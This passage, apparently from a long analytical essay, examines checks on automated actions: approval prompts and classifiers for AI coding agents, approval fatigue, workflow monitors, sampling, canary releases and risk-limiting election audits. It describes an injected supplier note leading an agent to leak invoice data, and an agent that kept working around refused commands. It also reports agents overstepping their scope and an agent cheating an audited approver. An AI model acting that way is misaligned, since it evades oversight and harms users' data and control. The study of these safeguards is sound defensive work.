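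The switch only has to check whether a rescue is still possible, not whether the complex controller is right or what its goal is. The switch is therefore far simpler than the controller it supervises, which brings it closer to Anderson's third requirement. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs a sophisticated flight controller with a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System applies the same principle to a human pilot. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, when blood drains from the brain, or become disoriented and fly into the ground. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the system, and the Air Force began using it in 2014. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment,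 and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the escape path is about to come within a safety margin of the ground, the system takes control, flies that path and then hands the aircraft back to the pilot.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 went into a steep supersonic dive while his instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student survived. By July 2019, Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven incidents, and later counts reach about a dozen aircraft. These are fairly convincing as saves because a pilot who had not reacted by the time the system took over had almost no time left, although nobody can rerun an incident without the system to confirm it.

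Acting late also keeps false alarms rare. The designers ranked their goals as "do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions", since pilots would switch off a system that interrupted their normal flying. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, and ten seconds before impact a deliberate dive looks much like an accidental one. Suppose the pilot is unconscious in one of 1,000 steep dives. A system that acted ten seconds early would take over in all 1,000, so its false block rate would be 100 percent. If it waits until the last recoverable moment, nearly all the conscious pilots have already pulled up. If only one of them hasn't, the system takes over for that pilot and the unconscious one, and its false block rate is 1 in 999.

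Waiting makes the system's decision more accurate because the pilot's behaviour provides more evidence, but it leaves no time for a second attempt. The calculation has to be right about the terrain, the aircraft's position and how quickly it can climb. The recovery can fail even if it begins on time, if the map is wrong by more than the safety margin or the aircraft pulls up more slowly than predicted.

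## Human approval before an action runs

An approval prompt describes a proposed action, and the software holds that action until a person allows or refuses it. The check is binding and fails closed, meaning that nothing happens if nobody answers. By contrast, the F-16's collision avoidance system takes control when the pilot fails to react.

A person asked to approve an action can stop a bad one only if they understand the command, foresee what it would change and notice that they don't want this. They then have to refuse, which usually delays their own work. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. They point out that one request, such as reorganising a program's login code, can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command and call to an outside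 service.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle an agent's permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the survey's permission questions, only 48 percent said they read requests carefully, while about a third said they skim and a fifth approve by default. Requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges make 77 percent look more closely, and unexpected requests do so for 64 percent. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time.

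A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic calls this *approval fatigue*, where people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Surveys probably understate it, because people may not notice their own inattention or want to admit it.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

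The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two stopped the command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
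| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A system that required approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught and 5 percent of those it missed. The 5 percent figure is imprecise because it is based on only six refusals, but it provides no evidence that tired reviewers make up for what a classifier misses.

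Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, not the same person over time. Some of the drop may occur because testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even testers who had seen few prompts approved more than four out of five dangerous commands.

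Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the testers were not protecting their own systems. A developer whose customer records are at stake would probably check more carefully than someone paid to work in a test environment. But the testers may also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The study reports only how often the testers and the classifier missed dangerous commands, not how often they stopped harmless ones. It also used clearly dangerous commands, and the classifier missed far more in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous cases.

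These limits make 13.6 percent a poor estimate for any particular workplace. They cast less doubt on the classifier's lead over the testers, who would have had to refuse six and a half times as many commands to match it. For routine prompts and obvious dangers, the classifier is very likely the better check. Willison accepts this but stresses that the classifier still let 11 percent through, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

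### What users do in ordinary work

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 3 percent of the actions were bad, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic offers better evidence by contrasting this rate with how users respond when Claude presents a plan for a whole task. They reject 39 percent of these plans, so they clearly read some of what the agent shows them. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different design, so the 39 percent measures engagement more than how well users detect danger.

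According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have either used the mode that skips all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. The actions in those sessions never reach a reviewer, so approval fatigue makes reviewers less likely to see a bad action, as well as less likely to recognise one.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

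This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and habits. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions was flagged. If the safety systems had flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, the harm they found would come to 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking.

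Data from open-source projects also fit approval fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents during seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of the requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

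The same pattern would appear if the agents' code had improved, and their developers did update the agents that year. Yu and colleagues think habituation is more likely, because they expect a reviewer whose trust was justified to approve more code but inspect it just as closely. But they used the number of comments to measure inspection, and even an attentive reviewer has less to comment on when the code is better. They did not measure code quality, so their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

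### Standing rules that say "ask"

Someone tired of approval prompts could decide once, in advance, what an agent may do. Yan, whose proxy holds uncertain tool calls for the user to review, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks, and the other seven overreached, for instance by reading private messages or publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

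| Design | People | Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | The person decided on all 18 actions | 18 | 60% | 142 s |
| Automated review | 44 | A model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven that overreached | 10 | 54% | 120 s |
| Standing rules | 35 | The person first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data | 10.9 | 40% | 129 s |

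The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 32). Their difference from the group with automated review was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", so most left the decision until an action came up. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreaching actions between them. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. People were asked to approve the other 199, and they approved 133. About nine in ten of the overreaching actions that went ahead therefore had a person's explicit approval.

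This group approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions it was asked about, while the group that decided on every action approved only 40 percent. The reason is unclear. People who had chosen "never" for a category received no prompts in it, so those who did receive them were probably more permissive to begin with. But that cannot explain the whole gap, because 60 percent of all 245 actions went ahead, including those decided by the rules. People who had written rules may have assumed that these would block anything serious, but Yan's experiment did not test this. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

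Every action in the day that touched private data was an overreach, so a "never" rule for private data would have blocked them all without blocking anything the tasks required. Only 10 of the 35 people chose that rule, but the others had reasons to hesitate. They could not know in advance which actions the day would include, and in the other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

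Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, whether or not the person minded. Some of the "misses" are therefore useful extras that people chose to accept. For example, 30 of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many travellers would welcome that call. This explanation is less plausible for private messages, which 12 of the same 34 people let the assistant read, as did 17 of the 23 people in the rules group who were asked.

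Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Among the people assigned at random, the gap between rules and approval of each action was slightly larger, at 25 points.

### Showing what the steps add up to

Some requests look harmless even to an attentive person, because the approval prompt shows only the last step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it breaks the user's rule.

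Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers act as reviewers, 20 for each of four kinds of prompt. Each person decided on six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
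| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the auditor example, the last version would show the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer would still have to work out that this broke the rule.

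It is clear that giving people the relevant facts helped, but less certain that combining those facts into a statement also helps. After adjustment, the combined statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers did equally badly with both versions, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each. One sentence may be too short to explain a file that has passed through several others. Hossain and colleagues did not test what happens when the statement is wrong. A reviewer who relies on a wrong statement might do worse than one who reads the log.

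Better prompts take longer to read. At the median times in the table, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the combined statement. People who find this tedious may go back to approving actions without reading the prompts, and a 20-minute session with 12 decisions is too short to show whether they would.

Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so the reviewers had good reason to be suspicious. In Yan's experiment, 7 of 18 actions overreached, and in Anthropic's, each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The refusal rates were 45 percent with the short description, 60 percent in the Yan group that decided on every action, and 14 percent in Anthropic's study. The three studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gaps in refusal rates to the frequency of bad requests alone, but Anthropic's setting is much closer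 to real work.

When unsafe requests are rare, people can refuse many more harmless requests than unsafe ones. Suppose 1 request in 100 is unsafe and people keep the error rates in the table. With the combined statement, they would have a 76 percent chance of stopping the unsafe request and would also refuse 14 harmless ones. With the short description, they would have a 45 percent chance of stopping it and would refuse about eight harmless ones.

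### Losing the skill to check

If software does most of the checking, people may lose the ability to take over when it fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that this can happen even in an organisation that plans sensibly and bears all the losses from its errors.

The model measures how well people and software together can tell faulty work from sound work by a number d′. Its square is a sum of three parts: a baseline of 0.25 for what untrained people can see, the trained skill K, and the contribution C of the automated checker. In Gan and Gan's numerical example, which accepts a false block rate of 5 percent:

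d′² = 0.25 + K + C

P(error detected) = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Take a weak checker with C = 2.25. With a skill of 5.12, the organisation detects 87 percent of errors, and if the skill fell to 0.48 it would detect only 53 percent. With a strong checker, C = 16, the same loss of skill lowers detection only from 99.9 to 99.3 percent. Maintaining skill costs money, so an organisation with a strong checker has little reason to pay for it. The difference shows only when the checker fails:

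| Automated checker | Skill the organisation keeps | Errors detected while the checker works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The strong checker is still better on average. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation using it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one using the weak checker. These figures assume that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. An attacker who waits for the strong checker to fail, or causes it to fail, faces a miss rate of 21.5 percent.

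Training people after the checker has failed comes too late for the first decisions. If people lose 10 percent of their skill per period and new training takes four periods to take effect, the organisation has to start with about 1.37 times the skill it needs (1/0.9³).

All these percentages come from chosen inputs, not measurements of real reviewers. The mechanism also depends on people and software being substitutes. If a tool produces evidence that only an expert can interpret, a better tool can make expertise more valuable.

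Gan and Gan cite real cases in which people did worse without their usual aid. In a study of colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of procedures before AI assistance was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may have changed too. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than total experience was. US rules already require nuclear reactor operators who work fewer than seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in a quarter to complete 40 hours of supervised practice before returning to normal duty.

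For AI agents, the argument applies to people who read code and diagnose faults. It is a weak reason to keep routine approval prompts, because someone who approves 97 percent of them, often without reading, gets little practice. Gan and Gan similarly write that requiring human clicks doesn't establish that anyone is learning.

### What people know that the software does not

Wang and colleagues argue that agents need human decisions because only the user knows some of the relevant facts. A user who asks an agent to "fix this bug" hasn't told it which files are confidential or how much risk they will accept, and no model can recover information that nobody has given it. For example, most of the out-of-scope actions in the tests by Yang and colleagues involved unstated rules.

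Wang and colleagues also argue from industry practice, since every product they examined in April 2026 kept people involved in security decisions. That argument is somewhat weaker now that Claude Code starts in auto mode by default, although users still set its limits. The argument from missing knowledge shows that people have the information, but they may not use it when they answer their fortieth prompt of the day. Stating a rule once, before the work starts, can convey the same knowledge without relying on anyone's attention later.

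People seem to contribute more when they judge a whole plan than when they approve single commands. Plans come up less often than approval prompts, and they show what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command often doesn't. Refusing a plan can also rule out an approach, whereas an agent that is refused one command can still look for another way to do the same thing. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking but carried on, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new method respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore want tools to distinguish "you may not read my passwords file" from "do not attempt anything that needs my password".

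Approving a plan doesn't make every later step acceptable. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent changed others as well. Either the approved plan has to limit what the agent can do afterwards, or someone has to compare the later steps with the plan.

The remaining option is to ask people rarely, and only about actions that matter. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an earlier prototype by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. The prototype used a small model to approve the routine 90 percent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. At that rate, 50 prompts would become five. The account is a customer story on Anthropic's website and doesn't include the number of bad actions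 the reviewers caught.

Hossain and colleagues similarly propose that a monitor block forbidden results and send uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. The monitor they built tracks which files the agent made from which data. In tests with two agents, it reduced the runs with an unsafe effect from 52 to 6 of 120 for one and from 58 to 7 for the other, but each agent completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. When the monitor's records were incomplete, blocking every uncertain case cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77 percent.

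Asking for approval only rarely won't by itself make reviews reliable. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, before 50 prompts could have tired them. A reviewer of rare, serious actions would also have more at stake, more time and, ideally, the fuller evidence that helped Hossain's volunteers. These advantages are plausible, but none of these studies tested them together on people responsible for a real system. An organisation can test its own reviewers, as Gan and Gan recommend, by planting known errors among the real cases and recording how many errors the reviewers catch and how many sound cases they reject.

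## Statistical checks on batches, releases and elections

Reviewers who cannot examine every action properly can examine a random sample instead. If each action takes effect separately and nobody can undo it, checking a random share q of the actions stops, on average, at most a share q of the bad ones. This limit holds because q is the chance that the check covers a bad action, which is one factor in the four-factor product, and the product cannot exceed any of its factors.

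Suppose a company sends thousands of payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent, and its reviewers hold and examine a random 5 percent. They catch about five of the fraudulent payments, and the other 95 or so go out. The sample has a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including at least one fraudulent payment, so the company will almost certainly learn that it has a problem. But even if it holds every payment after catching the first fraudulent one, about 19 others (0.95/0.05) will already have gone out on average.

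Reviewers can stop more than a share q if they can identify the risky payments and examine those first. They can also stop far more with a random sample when a single decision determines whether many items go ahead.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector tests random items from a batch, called a lot, and uses the result to accept or reject the whole lot. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, the US military first applied the method to bullets in the Second World War, since testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

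If 1 percent of a large lot is faulty, the chance that n random items are all sound is 0.99ⁿ, which is just under 5 percent for 299 items. If an inspector tests 299 items from a lot of 100,000 and rejects the lot after finding any fault, there is a 95 percent chance that none of the 1,000 faulty items will be shipped, even though only 0.3 percent of the lot was tested. If the items had been shipped separately, testing 299 of them would have stopped about three faulty ones.

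The same approach could work for an AI agent that prepares 100,000 changes to a database, provided none takes effect until someone approves the whole set. A sample of 299 would probably reveal a mistake that affects 1 percent of the changes. It would almost certainly miss a single malicious change, which has only a 0.3 percent chance of being in the sample.

The strict rule also rejects many fairly good lots. If only one item in 1,000 is faulty, a sample of 299 contains at least one faulty item 26 percent of the time. Inspectors can reject fewer of these lots by allowing a few faulty items and taking a second sample when the first is inconclusive. For lots of 401 to 10,000 items, the US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) starts with a sample of 34. The inspector accepts the lot if none is faulty, rejects it if four or more are, and otherwise tests 34 more. For lots above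 100,000, the first sample is still only 52 items.

### Tests that can stop at any time

The statistician Abraham Wald took this idea further in 1945 with a test that can reach a decision after every single observation. His *sequential probability ratio test* compares two hypotheses, A and B, by means of a score that starts at 1:

new score = old score × P(observation if A is true) / P(observation if B is true)

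A high score favours A and a low one favours B. The tester stops as soon as the score crosses an upper or lower limit, so close cases need more observations than clear ones.

If B is true, each multiplication leaves the score unchanged on average, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. A tester who accepts A only when the score reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of accepting it wrongly, no matter how often they check the score.

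Ordinary significance tests lack this protection. A test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time if someone runs it once, on a sample of a size fixed in advance. Each further test as data accumulate gives random variation another chance to cause a false alarm. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports 100 simulated comparisons between two identical sources of data, with a test for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary tests, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while a sequential test raised none.

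Such *always-valid* tests use a stricter threshold, so that the whole series of looks has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. This makes them less precise at each look. For example, if a company uses 1,000 observations to estimate what share of users wait less than any given time for a video, the formulas in the Netflix paper give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for a single look and 9 for unlimited looks. Matching the single-look precision would take about four times as many observations. An always-valid test is therefore useful when a company needs to keep looking so that it can stop a serious fault early, but an ordinary test is better if it will look only once.

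### Staged software releases

If a company sends a new software version to everyone at once, a fault can reach every user before anyone detects it. In a staged release, or *canary test*, a small random group of users gets the new version first and a control group keeps the old one. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, describe this as a quality gate. If the new version performs significantly worse, the gate blocks it until developers fix the problem.

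The people in the test group already have the new version while the check runs, so the check has to be fast to limit any harm to them. Everyone else is protected because the wider release does not begin until the check is finished.

Netflix, where Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian worked, used its sequential test on real releases of its app, with the false alarm rate limited to 1 percent. In one release, a bug stopped titles from playing on several devices. The system flagged the problem after 11.08 seconds because successful starts were arriving more slowly from the test group. In another release, titles took longer to start, and the alert came after about 65 seconds. The company's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. If 1,000 people in a test group press play each minute, about 185 do so in 11 seconds and 30,000 in half an hour.

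The test compares the whole range of waiting times because the average may not change if most users wait slightly less but a few wait much longer. Netflix's engineers consider such long waits unacceptable even when they are rare.

A sound version also needs a way to pass, since a test that stops only when it finds a fault could run forever. Developers therefore choose the largest difference they would consider harmless, and the test passes once there is high confidence that the true difference is smaller.

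Lindon and colleagues present two successes but don't report how many faults the system missed. They note that data from rarely used devices arrive slowly, which delays detection. A canary test also cannot catch a fault that first appears after the test ends, such as one that takes a week of use to develop. An alert keeps the faulty version from other users, but the test group still needs a rollback to the old version.

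### Risk-limiting election audits

Certifying the winner of an election is a single decision based on many ballots. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the sample never gives that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and where the law makes the audit binding, the hand count decides the election. Despite its name, an audit that must finish before certification is a holding check, because certification, the commit point, cannot happen until the audit is finished.

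The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. Lindeman and Stark (2012) stress that this holds whatever caused the error, including a software bug, a configuration mistake or fraud. With a 5 percent risk limit, the audit misses a wrong outcome at most 5 percent of the time. This doesn't mean that 5 percent of certified winners are wrong, since most reported outcomes may be right to begin with. The audit cannot overturn a correct outcome if the full hand count is accurate.

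The guarantee depends on the paper ballots. If someone has added, removed or altered them, even a full hand count may confirm the wrong winner. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that the ballots are intact, the audit "might be mere theater". They prefer ballots that voters mark themselves, because voters may not read what a machine prints for them. Officials cannot audit paperless voting machines this way.

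### BRAVO at a 5 percent risk limit

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) applied Wald's test to elections. Its method needs no data from the voting machines beyond the reported result. *PROVIDENCE* (2022), which presents a later method, calls BRAVO the most popular audit of its kind. Suppose two candidates have a reported result of 55 to 45 percent, and the risk limit is 5 percent.

1. The score starts at 1.
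2. Officials draw one ballot at random from all those cast.
3. If it shows a vote for the reported winner, they multiply the score by 0.55/0.50, or 1.10. If it shows a vote for the loser, they multiply by 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. A ballot with no valid vote leaves the score as it is.
4. If the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit, the audit confirms the winner and stops. Otherwise they draw another ballot, and they may switch to a full hand count at any time.

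If the first 600 ballots split 330 to 270, matching the reported result, the score is 1.10³³⁰ × 0.90²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, and the audit can stop. A split of 320 to 280 gives a score of only 2.7, so the audit continues.

If the election was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.10 or 0.90. These average to 1, as in the gambler's fair game, so the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is even smaller.

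When the reported result is accurate, the average sample is given by a simple approximation, which Rivest (2015), in *DiffSum*, also uses:

average number of ballots ≈ 2 × ln(1/α) / m²

Here α is the risk limit and m is the margin as a fraction of the votes. Each ballot raises the logarithm of the score by about m²/2 on average, and the logarithm has to rise from 0 to ln(1/α), which is about 3 for a 5 percent limit.

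| Margin | Average ballots at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 |
| 10 points | 600 |
| 5 points | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 15,000 |
| 1 point | 60,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of ballots officials need to sample. The total number of ballots barely affects the sample size, so the method saves the most counting in large elections with a clear winner. Lindeman and colleagues calculated the average sample needed for each of 255 state presidential contests from 1992 to 2008, and the median was 307 ballots. In a town with 50,000 ballots and a 2-point margin, officials might as well count everything. Rivest suggests switching to a full count once the sample reaches about 4 percent of the ballots.

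Officials usually draw ballots for an audit in large rounds, because fetching them one at a time from storage is slow. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) report in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* that a 90 percent chance of finishing in one round requires two to four times as many ballots as an audit needs on average. To save time before certification, they propose that poll workers start sampling on election night, before anyone knows the margin. In the 2016 presidential election, a 1 percent sample would have had at least a 99 percent chance of confirming the outcome in 42 states at a 5 percent risk limit, assuming that the reported results were correct.

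BRAVO can also lead to a full count when the reported winner did win. *ClipAudit* (2017) gives the example of a candidate who reportedly won 70 percent of the vote but actually won 60 percent. The sample fits a tie slightly better than a 70 percent win, so the audit will probably go to a count of all 50,000 ballots. The count would confirm the right winner, so the harm from this false alarm is the extra labour.

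A *comparison audit* needs far fewer ballots if the voting system has recorded how it read each one. Officials compare those readings with the paper. At a 10 percent risk limit and a 5-point margin, BRAVO needs about 1,800 ballots on average, while a method described by Lindeman and Stark can stop after 96 if officials find no discrepancies. Every Colorado county that counts by machine uses comparison audits, according to Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws*.

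### Which laws let an audit change the result

The mathematics guarantees only that a wrong outcome will probably lead to a full hand count. State law determines whether that count changes the official result.

| State | When the audit takes place | Effect on the official result |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Before certification | A full hand count replaces the unofficial result |
| Rhode Island | After the unofficial final count | A full hand count replaces the reported votes |
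| Colorado | Before the results become final | The results of a recount are binding |
| Georgia | Before certification | The law does not say |
| Ohio | After the official declaration | Officials must amend the result if the audit shows they should |
| Michigan | After certification and any recounts | None |

Virginia's risk-limiting audits are binding but cover only some races. Under the Code of Virginia's *Risk-limiting audits*, officials select certain contests at random and exclude any race in which the top two candidates are within one percentage point of each other. This avoids the audits that would need the largest samples, but it leaves out the races in which a small counting error could most easily change the winner. Candidates in those races have to rely on the separate recount law.

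Colorado can tell a county to delay its final results until the county finishes any further counting, so a slow audit doesn't have to miss the deadline. Rhode Island's statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Post-election audits*, makes a full hand count the basis of the official result.

An audit can come before certification and still lack clear authority to change the result. Georgia counted all its presidential ballots by hand in November 2020 and confirmed the winner, but the hand-counted totals did not replace the reported ones. A 2026 law extended the audits to more contests and capped the risk limit at 6 percent that year and 5 percent from 2028. According to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*, it is still unclear whether the audit results are binding.

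Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Audit of election results* (2025), the audit normally starts at least six days after the official declaration of results, but election boards must correct that declaration if necessary. The law lets a board hand-count a fixed percentage of ballots instead of doing a risk-limiting audit, but this method gives no guaranteed risk limit.

Michigan audits an election only after the results are certified. State law keeps ballots and machines sealed until certification and any recounts are over, so the audits for November 2024 began in January, after the state's presidential electors had voted. The Michigan Bureau of Elections' *2024 November General Election* (2025) reports that officials hand-counted nearly 120,000 ballots and that no candidate's total changed by more than 11 votes, which is good evidence that the machines counted accurately. However, Verified Voting's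 *Michigan Audit Laws* notes that the audit "has no bearing on certified election results", so it could not have corrected a wrong result.

Risk-limiting audits remain less common than simpler ones. In the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's survey on the 2024 election (2026), 24 percent of states reported requiring a risk-limiting audit and 68.4 percent a traditional manual audit. Risk-limiting audits in Virginia and Colorado in November 2025 confirmed the reported results, as earlier ones in Michigan and Georgia had. These audits show that officials can carry out the procedure, but none had to correct a wrong winner.

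### Random audits as a deterrent

A random audit can also prevent bad actions that it never examines, if people expect to be caught. Suppose a cheat gains V if a bad action succeeds, loses L if caught, and has a chance p of being caught. In the model used by Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, catching the cheat also stops the action. If a false report costs the same to prepare as an honest one, cheating doesn't pay when:

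p × (V + L) ≥ V

If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 2, p must be at least one third. Because p is the audit rate multiplied by the chance that an audit recognises the problem, the audit rate must be higher than one third if auditors sometimes miss problems.

When the audit comes after an irreversible action, the cheat keeps the gain and the condition becomes p × L ≥ V. The required chance in the example rises from one third to one half. If the gain is larger than the penalty, auditing every action will not deter someone who weighs only these two amounts. A large penalty does little to deter a thief who expects to stay anonymous, and penalties do not deter accidental software faults like the one at Knight Capital.

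Deterrence also fails if cheats can predict what the auditors will examine. Election rules guard against this by making officials commit to the reported counts before they draw the sample. Rhode Island must publish the machine count for every unit it might audit before it selects any of them, and Colorado generates its random sample at a public meeting 13 days after the election.

Bańka and Chudziak tested random audits on two AI agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A trader agent proposed trades with a short list of checkable claims, and a risk manager agent approved or rejected them. When 30 percent of proposals were audited, 0.2 percent of approved trades broke the rules. When Bańka and Chudziak raised the gain from cheating to 2 and cut the penalty to 1, the figure was still only 0.4 percent. They interpret this as deterrence.

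Another possible explanation is that the trader rarely cheated, whether or not it was audited. By the paper's own formula, with a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1, deterrence requires a two-thirds chance of being caught, which auditing 30 percent of proposals cannot provide. Under the original incentives, fewer than 1 percent of approved trades broke the rules even without audits. When each audit checked only one randomly chosen claim, the audits caught nothing, yet bad approvals stayed at 0.6 percent, compared with 1.0 percent when audits checked all four claims. A better test would start with an agent that often cheats when nobody audits it, then raise the audit rate and see whether the cheating falls.

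## Procedures that make an action wait

A risk-limiting audit can correct an election result only if certification waits for it. Other procedures also stop bad actions, either by delaying them until a check has had time to finish or by requiring more than one person to agree. These procedures work without making anyone better at judging the actions.

- Under *dual control*, two people must take part in the same step, for instance by turning two keys to open a vault.
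- *Separation of duties* gives different steps to different people. For example, the employee who adds a supplier to the accounts cannot also approve payments to it.
- A *waiting period* sets a minimum time between a proposal and its commit point.
- An appeal or review has *suspensive effect* if the decision cannot take effect while the appeal or review is pending. A tenant whose appeal against eviction has suspensive effect stays in the home until the court rules. Without it, the tenant may win after the landlord has already let the home to someone else.

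A waiting period makes it more likely that a check finishes before the action takes effect. A second person may notice a fault that the first missed, and makes it harder for a dishonest employee to act alone. But extra time doesn't help if nobody examines the action, and neither does a second person who simply agrees.

### Mergers before 1976

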